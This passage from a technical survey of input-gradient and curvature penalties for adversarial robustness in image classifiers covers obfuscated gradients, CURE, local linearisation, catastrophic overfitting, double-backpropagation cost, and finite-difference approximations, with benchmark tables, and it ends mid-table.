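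### Obfuscated gradients and the checks that followed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Some put a non-differentiable step in front of the classifier, some made random changes to the image or the network, and some ran a long internal computation through which gradients vanish or explode.

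The attacker can get around each kind of obfuscated gradient, by replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, averaging the gradient over the randomness, or changing variables to remove the long computation. These attacks reduced six of the seven defences to a robust accuracy between 0% and 9%, not counting the adversarial training that some of them added. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, PGD training, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

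None of the seven was an input-gradient penalty. Training with such a penalty can still cause masking, because the network can lower the penalty by saturating the softmax or by moving its steep parts away from the training points.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
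- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these signs means that the white-box attack is not working properly. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the signs.

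Researchers now expect defences to be tested with attacks that do not depend on the target's gradients at the original image, such as transferred attacks and the Square Attack in AutoAttack. Square Attack tries changes of the full size ε, so in the opening example it would find adversarial images as soon as ε exceeded 0.02. AutoAttack also deals with the problem behind defensive distillation, because one of its PGD versions maximises a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits grow 100-fold.

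### A bound with three conditions

Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what a network needs besides a small gradient. They use a loss ℓ equal to the largest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It is negative exactly when the network is right, and −ℓ(x) is the lead of the correct class, or the loss gap. The first-order damage formula ignores higher-order terms. Finlay and Oberman collect all of these terms in one number, the largest error of the linear approximation:

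ω(ε) = the maximum of ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x) · v over all inputs x and all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

The product ∇ℓ(x) · v is at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so every allowed perturbation satisfies

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε).

If the right-hand side is negative, no perturbation of size ε can cause a misclassification. Rearranged, the network is robust at x if

−ℓ(x) − ω(ε) > ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*.

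The loss gap must therefore be large, the gradient small and the error of the linear approximation small. Running a network at a very high temperature satisfies only the last two, because it pulls all the probabilities together and closes the gap. Defensive distillation satisfies only the first two. For the logistic unit with weights 100 times as large, the gap is almost 1 and the gradient norm of ℓ is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Without the error term ω, the bound would guarantee robustness up to a distance of nearly 500,000. But a move of 0.04 raises ℓ from −1 to 0, so ω(0.04) is at least 1, which cancels the whole gap.

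The next table uses values that Finlay and Oberman measured on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations. The last two columns show the gap that an image with an average gradient would need, which is ω(ε) plus ε times the mean gradient norm.

| Training | Mean gradient norm | ω(0.5) | ω(1) | Gap needed at ε = 0.5 | Gap needed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 | 3.33 | 6.18 |
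| Adversarial, trained at 2/255 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The bound covers no image for the ordinary network, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1 and ω(0.5) = 1.80 would be too large even with a gradient of zero. For the weaker gradient penalty, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 doubles the gradient's contribution to the needed gap, from 0.29 to 0.58, but multiplies ω by six. The stronger penalty keeps both small. Part of the reason may be that Finlay and Oberman used finite differences instead of exact double backpropagation, and finite differences also penalise the error of the linear approximation.

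These figures are estimates, so the bounds computed from them are not certificates. The definition of ω takes a maximum over every possible input and perturbation, and nobody can search them all. Finlay and Oberman instead sampled the largest error in batches of real images, fitted an extreme-value distribution to these samples and used the value that the distribution exceeds with probability 0.001. The resulting bound was wrong on some test images. The estimate also seems to depend heavily on the method used to make it. According to the table, an image with a gap above 0.37 and an average gradient should be safe at ε = 0.5 under the weaker penalty, but their computed bound covered only 1% of the test images at that ε. The ω behind that result was probably much larger than 0.08.

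A true certificate needs an upper limit on curvature that holds everywhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds one from limits for each layer. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limit for the whole network is the sum of the layers' curvature limits, and training can penalise that sum. The method rules out ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero and whose curvature therefore has no finite limit.

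### Penalising curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training reduces curvature, although its objective has no curvature term. They fine-tuned an image classifier on adversarial examples and computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The large eigenvalues shrank sharply, and one attack step then worked nearly as well as many. With pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The more linear network was thus the more robust one. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear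 function is vulnerable only if it is steep.

Suppose the loss must rise by c before the network errs, g is the input gradient and ν > 0 is the largest eigenvalue of H. If the loss is approximately quadratic, a perturbation of length r raises it by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs:

r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

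With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the bound is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.36 at ν = 10 and 0.13 at ν = 100. At ν = 100, reducing the gradient to zero raises the bound only to 0.14. A gradient penalty therefore barely raises the bound where the curvature is high.

Their method, CURE, adds a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short distance h:

L + λ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂².

For small h, the difference is approximately hHz. Averaged over random Gaussian directions z, ‖Hz‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of H, by the same argument as for the random projection of the Jacobian. CURE instead uses one direction, the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1, because few directions have high curvature and the gradient tends to point along them. The cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial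 fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The distance h cannot be vanishingly small. A ReLU network's logits have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so an exact Hessian would miss the kinks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used h = 1.5 with pixel values from 0 to 255. (CURE would still fail on the opening example, where the gradient is exactly zero and gives no direction to look in.)

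After 20 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network kept 41.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Two more attacks were used to check for masking. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left it at 44.5%. A later test with a stronger attack gave 37.57%.

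### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

That test comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, who penalise the quantity in Finlay and Oberman's third condition directly, one image at a time:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇ₓL(x) · δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A few gradient steps find the δ for which the linear approximation is worst, and training then minimises

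L + λγ(ε, x) + μ|∇ₓL(x) · δ|.

The last term penalises the first-order damage in the same direction. With cross-entropy, a small γ already limits that damage to roughly √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the true class. This is because cross-entropy curves whenever the logits change and the network is unsure, so it can be nearly straight around a correctly classified image only if the logits barely change or the network is already confident. For the logistic unit with weights (3, −4) and an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.05, γ is 0.015 and p is 0.55, so the limit is 0.24, and the actual first-order damage was 0.158. Qin and colleagues still found that the extra term helped on ImageNet.

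They also found that, without such a penalty, networks trained against a weak attack (PGD with one or two steps) had a γ of around 10 and 0.0% accuracy under the strongest attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Penalising γ alone, with only two steps to find δ, gave 44.5% accuracy.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The strongest attack targets each wrong class separately and uses logit differences.

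| Training | Clean | Weak attack, 20 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | 80.76 | 39.76 | 37.57 |
| CURE, retrained by Qin and colleagues | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |
| Adversarial, retrained | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
| Local linearity | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 |

CURE gained almost eight points when retrained with a smooth activation and a different learning-rate schedule, so its published result understated how well the method works. Adversarial training scores highest under the weak attack but loses eight points under the strongest one, while the networks with a curvature or linearity penalty lose two or three. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may also involve some masking.

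On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the linearity penalty kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. The strongest attack required too much computation with 1,000 classes, so the evaluation used a weaker one on 1,000 test images. At ε = 16/255, no method kept more than 8% accuracy.

### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

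The 0.0% for one-step training is an instance of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the attack it trains on. Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation than training on PGD examples and often works for a while. Then, according to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly.

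In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to gradients that point in different directions at neighbouring inputs. Their penalty, GradAlign, is added to the loss on FGSM examples:

λ · average of [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))],

where η is uniform random noise within the allowed perturbation. The alignment penalties that aim for robustness directly compare a gradient with an image or an edge map, whereas this one compares it with the gradient at a neighbouring point. If the direction stays the same throughout the allowed region, one FGSM step is close to the best attack, and the training examples remain hard. The size of the gradient has no effect on the penalty. GradAlign prevented the collapse, also at larger perturbation sizes, and narrowed the gap to training with ten-step PGD.

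*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the linearity error |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇ₓL(x) · δ| for the same purpose. However, aligning gradients may not be necessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the logits at the two points instead, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the image noise, which also prevented the collapse.

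The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few FGSM examples have a lower loss than the original images even before the collapse. A step along the gradient can lower the loss only if the gradient changes along the way, so these examples are a sign of curvature. The thesis adds a penalty, AAER, that acts on them. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so its step matches such a gradient poorly. The paper's remedy adapts the attack's norm to the gradient and adds no gradient penalty. With a random start and a term that keeps predictions consistent, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

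Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse every 100 training batches. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction used in training and a PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. The collapse thus ends in gradient masking, and testing with only a weak iterative attack would have suggested an improvement, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

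Pan's own penalty is ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖₂², the squared change in the logits z between an image and its single-step adversarial example. It is a finite-difference estimate of how fast the logits change in the attack's direction. A second penalty uses another norm of the same change across a whole batch. Measuring the change from the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image made results worse, because training then flattened the gradient that the attack follows. Even with both penalties, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan therefore keeps a running average of the weights and restores it whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points.

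The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. Except for Pan's method, the figures come from a common benchmark, which keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, so plain FGSM training does not score zero. ELLE is a 2024 penalty on departures from local linearity.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
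|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| AAER, with added noise | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| Pan | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |

GradAlign holds up under a much harder test than the one it was designed for, and its results vary little between runs. ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10 means that some runs worked and others collapsed. Pan's method did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but Pan calculates that four runs cannot rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method's safeguard also depends on PGD detecting the problem. In one run without the safeguard, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the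 held-out images even though the network was no longer robust on the test images.

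## The cost of second derivatives and cheaper substitutes, from 2017

Double backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic per training step as ordinary training, because it makes four passes through the network instead of two. For large networks, memory and software support can be bigger obstacles than the arithmetic. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need only first derivatives, or no input gradient at all.

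### Counting the work

Etmann counted linear operations, each of which applies a layer's weights to a forward signal or the transposed weights to a backward signal. These operations take up most of the running time in most networks. With L layers, the forward pass takes L operations. The backward pass of ordinary training takes L − 1 because it can stop before computing the input gradient. Double backpropagation needs that gradient, so its second pass takes L operations. Its third pass also takes L, and its fourth takes L − 1.

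| Objective | Linear operations | With L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2L − 1 | 99 |
| Double backpropagation | 4L − 1 | 199 |
| Most other gradient penalties | 5L − 2 | 248 |
| Full Jacobian of 10 classes, simple method | L + 3CL − C | 1,540 |
| Full Jacobian of 10 classes, optimised | 2L − 1 + 2CL | 1,099 |

The table leaves out the products that form the weight gradients. Ordinary training needs one such product per layer and double backpropagation needs two, so including them would keep the ratio close to 2.

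Double backpropagation reuses its second pass to compute the ordinary weight gradient, but a penalty on some other gradient, such as that of a probability, needs a separate backward pass for the ordinary loss. This accounts for the extra L − 1 operations in the third row. The fourth pass and the ordinary backward pass both send a signal from the output towards the input through the same transposed weights, so a program can add the two signals and send them together. Automatic differentiation does this whenever it differentiates the sum of the loss and the penalty in a single call, which brings the count back to 4L − 1.

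A penalty on the full Jacobian of C classes needs a second and a third pass for every class. The simple method also repeats the fourth pass for every class. Etmann's optimised version uses the fact that, in a ReLU network, the result of the fourth pass is proportional to its starting value. The program adds up the starting values for all the classes and runs the pass once. This saves 29% of the operations with 10 classes and approaches a saving of one third as the number of classes grows. (Smooth activations add a σ″ term at each layer, but a program could sum that term over the classes in the same way.)

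With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the simple method takes 149,050 operations and the optimised one takes 100,099. Even the optimised method takes about 1,000 times as many operations as ordinary training. Exact Jacobian penalties are therefore impractical for such networks, whereas a random projection needs only one gradient per image.

### Memory and measured times

Ordinary training stores the values that each layer computes in the forward pass and discards them as the backward pass uses them. Double backpropagation has to keep them until the fourth pass and also store the values from the second pass. If all layers are the same size, this roughly doubles the memory for intermediate values, as doubling the network's depth would. The memory for the weights does not grow. On a GPU that ordinary training already fills, the user has to reduce the batch size or recompute some values instead of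 storing them.

Memory is also the main reason to prefer Etmann's algorithm for the full Jacobian. A program can compute the gradients of all C classes and differentiate the sum of their squares in one call. This already takes the smaller number of operations, but it stores C backward passes at once. Etmann's algorithm handles one class at a time, adds the results to running totals and deletes the rest, so it needs about as much memory as a single double backpropagation, however many classes there are.

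In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that gradient regularisation slightly more than doubled the time per batch on their small convolutional networks, which agrees with the predicted doubling in arithmetic. Adversarial training with a single attack step took closer to 3 times as long per batch as ordinary training, because it evaluates each batch, differentiates it and evaluates it again. Judging by Ross and Doshi-Velez's training curves, gradient-regularised networks may also need more batches to converge, which would add to the total training time but not to the time per batch.

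In larger networks, an input-gradient penalty can slow training more than the count of linear operations predicts. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained a 50-layer residual network and a vision transformer with an explicit penalty, and found this about 4 times slower than ordinary training. The count ignores the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which may explain part of the difference.

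### Software without second derivatives

Automatic differentiation can differentiate a backward pass only if it has a derivative rule for every operation in that pass. Tokui, Okuta and colleagues (2019) describe in *Chainer* how they met this condition in an early deep-learning library by writing each operation's backward computation with differentiable functions.

They also had to prevent a memory leak. If the library stores a gradient inside the input variable, the input refers to the gradient, and the gradient refers back to the input through the record of its computation. Python normally frees an object once nothing refers to it, so it does not free either one promptly. Chainer broke this cycle by keeping the user's variables separate from the record. A function that returns the gradients instead of storing them, like the one in the PyTorch code for double backpropagation, does not create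 the cycle.

Many of the tools that make large models practical violate the requirement that every step be differentiable. A fused attention kernel is a hand-written GPU routine that computes a transformer's attention in a single operation, without storing the large intermediate matrices. Its backward pass is also hand-written, and automatic differentiation cannot differentiate through it, so second derivatives require further hand-written routines. The alternative is to compute attention from elementary operations, which means storing the large matrices again.

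Sharded training divides a model's weights among many GPUs. Each GPU fetches a layer's weights just before it needs them and discards them afterwards. A library that schedules this fetching for one forward and one backward pass may not have the weights in place for the third and fourth passes of double backpropagation.

Compilers such as PyTorch's torch.compile, which turns a model's Python code into faster routines, have a similar limitation. PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025) explains that the compiler fixes the details of the backward pass when it compiles the forward pass, whereas uncompiled PyTorch works them out as the program runs. A user who tried to differentiate a compiled backward pass reported the error "torch.compile with aot_autograd does not currently support double backward" in *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding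 function is disabled*. The developers had added this error because, according to their description of the change, reproduced on SemanticDiff, the compiler had previously given incorrect results without warning. With a gradient penalty, such a fault would be hard to notice, because training would continue and the ordinary loss would still fall.

Uncompiled PyTorch supports second derivatives. In *Double backward in torch2.0?*, Qinyu asked about support for them, and another user replied with a working example that computes the second derivative of t³. Someone who wants an exact penalty can therefore switch off the compiler for the part of the program that needs it, which makes the program somewhat slower.

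### Finite differences instead of a second differentiation

In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman replaced double backpropagation with a method that uses only ordinary forward and backward passes. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient g and divide it by its length to get the direction d = g/‖g‖₂. If g is zero, set d to zero.
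2. Freeze d, so that later steps treat it as a fixed list of numbers.
3. Move the image a short distance h in this direction and compute the loss there.
4. Add λ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)² to the ordinary loss and backpropagate as usual.

The fraction in the last step is the average slope of the loss between the two images. As h shrinks, this slope approaches g · d, which is the length of g, so the squared slope approaches the double-backpropagation penalty.

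Freezing d introduces no first-order error, even though d also depends on the weights. A small change in the weights affects g · d by changing g and by rotating d. Because d has length 1, a small rotation moves it at right angles to itself. Since g points along d, the rotation has no first-order effect on g · d.

The weight gradient of the penalty is

2 · (L(x + hd) − L(x))/h · (∇_w L(x + hd) − ∇_w L(x))/h.

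The last factor is the difference of weight gradients that Ororbia and colleagues had used in DataGrad. The first factor, twice the slope, turns a penalty on the norm into a penalty on the squared norm.

For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the direction becomes d = sign(g)/√n, where n is the number of input values. The slope is then about ‖g‖₁/√n, so the penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm of g divided by n. For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072, so a given λ penalises the gradient much less than it would without the division by n.

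The method needs two forward passes, one backward pass to find the direction, and a backward pass from each of the two losses. This takes 5L − 2 linear operations, compared with 4L − 1 for double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman still found it about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain probably comes from the standard routines for first derivatives, which library developers have optimised heavily.

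### Why the approximation error may help

For a finite h, the measured slope equals the length of g plus the error of the linear approximation divided by h. Finlay and Oberman's robustness bound requires this error to be small, but double backpropagation does not directly control it. When the loss curves upwards, the error increases the measured slope, so penalising the slope also penalises the curvature.

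The table shows how much this can matter by comparing the exact penalty with the finite-difference version at two step lengths, for the same logistic unit and input as before.

| Unit | Exact penalty | h = 0.01 | h = 0.05 | Distance to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, −4), b = 0 | 5.07 | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.04 |
| w = (3, −4), b = 3 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.64 |
| w = (120, −160), b = 0 | 0.0045 | 0.046 | 1,809 | 0.04 |

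The exact penalty is lower for the huge weights than for raising the bias, which is the wrong way round because the huge weights mask the gradient. With a step of h = 0.01, the finite-difference penalty is already slightly lower for raising the bias. With h = 0.05, the step crosses the decision boundary and the penalty for the huge weights becomes enormous.

This benefit depends on the length of the step. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01 in the ℓ2 norm. An attack that changes every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so their step covers less than a hundredth of that distance. They compared the two methods only for speed, not robustness, so it is unclear how much the approximation error contributed to their results. Like CURE, the method fails where the gradient is exactly zero.

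A very short step can also be lost to rounding. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so a step of 0.01 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 0.00003. The 16-bit number formats common in large-scale training cannot represent such a small change to a value near 0.5, so the two images would become identical. Avoiding this requires either a longer step or 32-bit numbers for this part of the computation.

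### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one consumer GPU and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with four. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images with PGD, the C&W attack and two others, one of which uses no gradients, and counted only the most successful attack on each image. The table gives error rates in per cent for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. ImageNet errors are top-5, meaning that the true class is not among the five the network rates most probable.

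| Data and training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |
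| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.94 | 90.21 | 98.94 | 20.30 |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 7.66 | 70.56 | 97.53 | 32.60 |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 1 | 10.26 | 52.79 | 95.93 | 33.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger penalty came within 2 percentage points of the best adversarial training at 2/255, in less than half the training time. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about 5%. At 8/255, this is true of the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The one trained at 8/255 had an error almost 13 points lower than the penalty's, but its clean error was 16.33%. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 had lower errors than both penalised networks on all three measures, so the penalty's clearest advantage on this data set is its speed.

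The penalty compares more favourably on ℓ2 attacks. With λ = 1, it raised the average perturbation needed to fool the network on CIFAR-10 from 0.12 to 0.81, while the better of the two adversarially trained networks reached 0.74. However, both of those networks were trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network had a clean error of 20.31%.

On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time by 60% to 67% and greatly reduced the error at 2/255, but hardly any robustness remained at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to run ordinary multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so their finding that the two methods are competitive applies only to CIFAR-10. The experiment showed that an input-gradient penalty could run on a full-size image data set with four consumer GPUs.

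The extra time in these experiments mostly matches the operation counts. Including the products for the weight gradients, the finite-difference method should take about 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and seven-step adversarial training about 5.7 times as long. On CIFAR-10, the measured ratios were 2.5 for the finite-difference method and 5.3 to 5.9 for adversarial training. The increase on ImageNet was smaller, perhaps because part of the training time was spent on steps that the penalty does not repeat, such as loading images.

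### The approximated R1 penalty in video generators

The same obstacle arises in GAN training when the critic is a large transformer. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) starts from a diffusion model, which normally produces a video in many steps, and trains it to do so in one. The critic, which the paper calls a discriminator, is a copy of the pretrained diffusion network with extra attention blocks. Second derivatives would take less compute with a smaller critic, but deeper critics gave better image quality in the experiments.

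The usual stabiliser is the R1 penalty on the critic D. *SeedVR2* (2025), which applies the same training method to video restoration, explains that R1 is approximated to avoid higher-order gradients.

One can estimate the R1 penalty without any input gradient by comparing the critic's score for a real example with its score for a slightly noisy copy. If the noise ξ has independent entries with mean zero and variance σ², then to first order

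average of (D(x + ξ) − D(x))² ≈ σ²‖∇D(x)‖₂².

This follows from the averaging argument used for training with noise. The formula is exact for the earlier toy critic D(x) = ψx, so in that case the approximation has the same stabilising effect as R1.

Each training step then needs one extra forward and backward pass, about as much work as doubling the batch of real examples. Finlay and Oberman's method also needs a pass to find the steepest direction, but it measures the whole gradient in one step. A single random direction gives a noisy estimate, whose standard deviation is about 1.4 times its average if the noise is Gaussian. Averaging over a batch and many training steps reduces this error.

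Without the approximated penalty, the video model's critic loss soon fell to zero, training collapsed, and the generator produced only plates of colour. This shows that the penalty can stabilise a large GAN, but not that it works as well as exact R1 would.

### Lower sensitivity through the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues reduced input sensitivity without adding anything to the loss. They raised the learning rate until training was nearly unstable, which favours flat minima in the weights. As the link through the first layer suggests, this flatness can carry over to the input. They proved that a larger learning rate lowers curvature with respect to the input, assuming that training is close to convergence, that the loss has continuous second derivatives, and that a certain ratio between the sizes of the layers' values, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

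They wanted to make explanations of a network's predictions more stable, so they measured how much a small perturbation can change the direction of the input gradient. The score runs from 0 for no change to about 2 for a complete reversal. The table gives results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Residual network: accuracy (%) | Sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
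|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

The large learning rate nearly matched the explicit penalty in accuracy, was at least as good in stability, and took about a quarter of the training time. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and STL10, but did not test full ImageNet or pretrained transformers. They did not measure robust accuracy. A gradient that keeps its direction can still be large, so these results do not show that a large learning rate protects against attacks.

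### Choosing images with small gradients

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, changed the training data instead of the training objective. Their method, EasyCore, trains one network on all the images and records the norm of each image's input gradient after every pass through the data. It then trains new networks on only the images with the lowest average norm. The images it drops tend to be atypical, and Ramesh and colleagues argue that fitting them bends the decision boundary.

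The gradients need to be computed only once, because different networks rank the images similarly. The method uses the gradients only to select data, so it requires no second derivatives.

With 60% of CIFAR-100, EasyCore reached 31.88% robust accuracy, compared with 24.45% for a random selection of the same size. Clean accuracy fell from 73.76% to 72.01%. On ImageNet, keeping 40% of the images raised robust accuracy from 16.11% to 19.46% and lowered clean accuracy from 69.42% to 66.93%.

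These attacks were weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.8 brightness levels on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet, a tenth of the usual sizes. To resist an attack of 8 levels, the networks still needed adversarial training. When they were trained this way on 60% of CIFAR-100, EasyCore raised robust accuracy from 22.40% to 25.53%. The comparisons are with other subsets of the same size, so they do not show that discarding images is better than using them all.

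### Training without any input gradient

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, went further and avoided input gradients altogether. Their starting point is that a ReLU layer can be written as

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 that points along the negative entries of z. For example, if z = (1, −2), then v = (0, −1), and the formula gives (1, 0). Each ReLU layer therefore acts as the identity plus a correction in a single direction, and the forward pass already contains everything needed to compute that direction.

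For each hidden layer, the method passes the correction ReLU(z) − z through the remaining layers with their activations switched off. The result, φ, estimates how the layer's nonlinearity can shift the logits. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's original prediction and its prediction after a multiple of φ is added to the logits. It discourages the network from making predictions that would change under such a shift.

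Johnson and Rim tested whether these layers determine where a network is vulnerable. They computed the corresponding direction in input space for each ReLU layer and removed these directions from the perturbations that AutoAttack had found for an ordinary MNIST network. This cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

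Training with the penalty took about as much time as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and 40-step training for up to 1.2%. These perturbations are too small to test a defence well, since the undefended network kept 88.40% accuracy even under attacks of 7.5%. Multi-step training did better against larger perturbations, which switch ReLU units on or off, so that the expansion no longer describes the network.

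The computation the method needs would also grow quickly with depth. The correction from each hidden layer has to pass through all the layers above it, which takes L(L − 1)/2 linear operations for L layers. A small MNIST network with four weight layers needs only 6, before any rewriting of its pooling layers. A 50-layer network needs 1,225 before the backward pass, compared with 199 in total for double backpropagation.

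## Smooth activations and ImageNet models, from 2024

Before 2024, nobody had shown that a penalty on the input gradient alone could compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then used exact double backpropagation to come within 5 percentage points of adversarial training. The penalty worked with smooth activations but failed with ReLU, which many of the earlier experiments had used.

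### Jumps in the penalty of a ReLU network

The input gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. Changing the weights can also switch units, so a gradient penalty is discontinuous in the weights, even though the ordinary loss is continuous.

A single unit is enough to show this. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) with b = −1, and let the penalty be the squared slope of f at x = 1. The unit is active there only if w is above 1, and its slope is then w. The table compares the ReLU unit with the same unit using GELU, a smooth activation that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

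| w | ReLU: penalty | ReLU: gradient for b | GELU: penalty | GELU: gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
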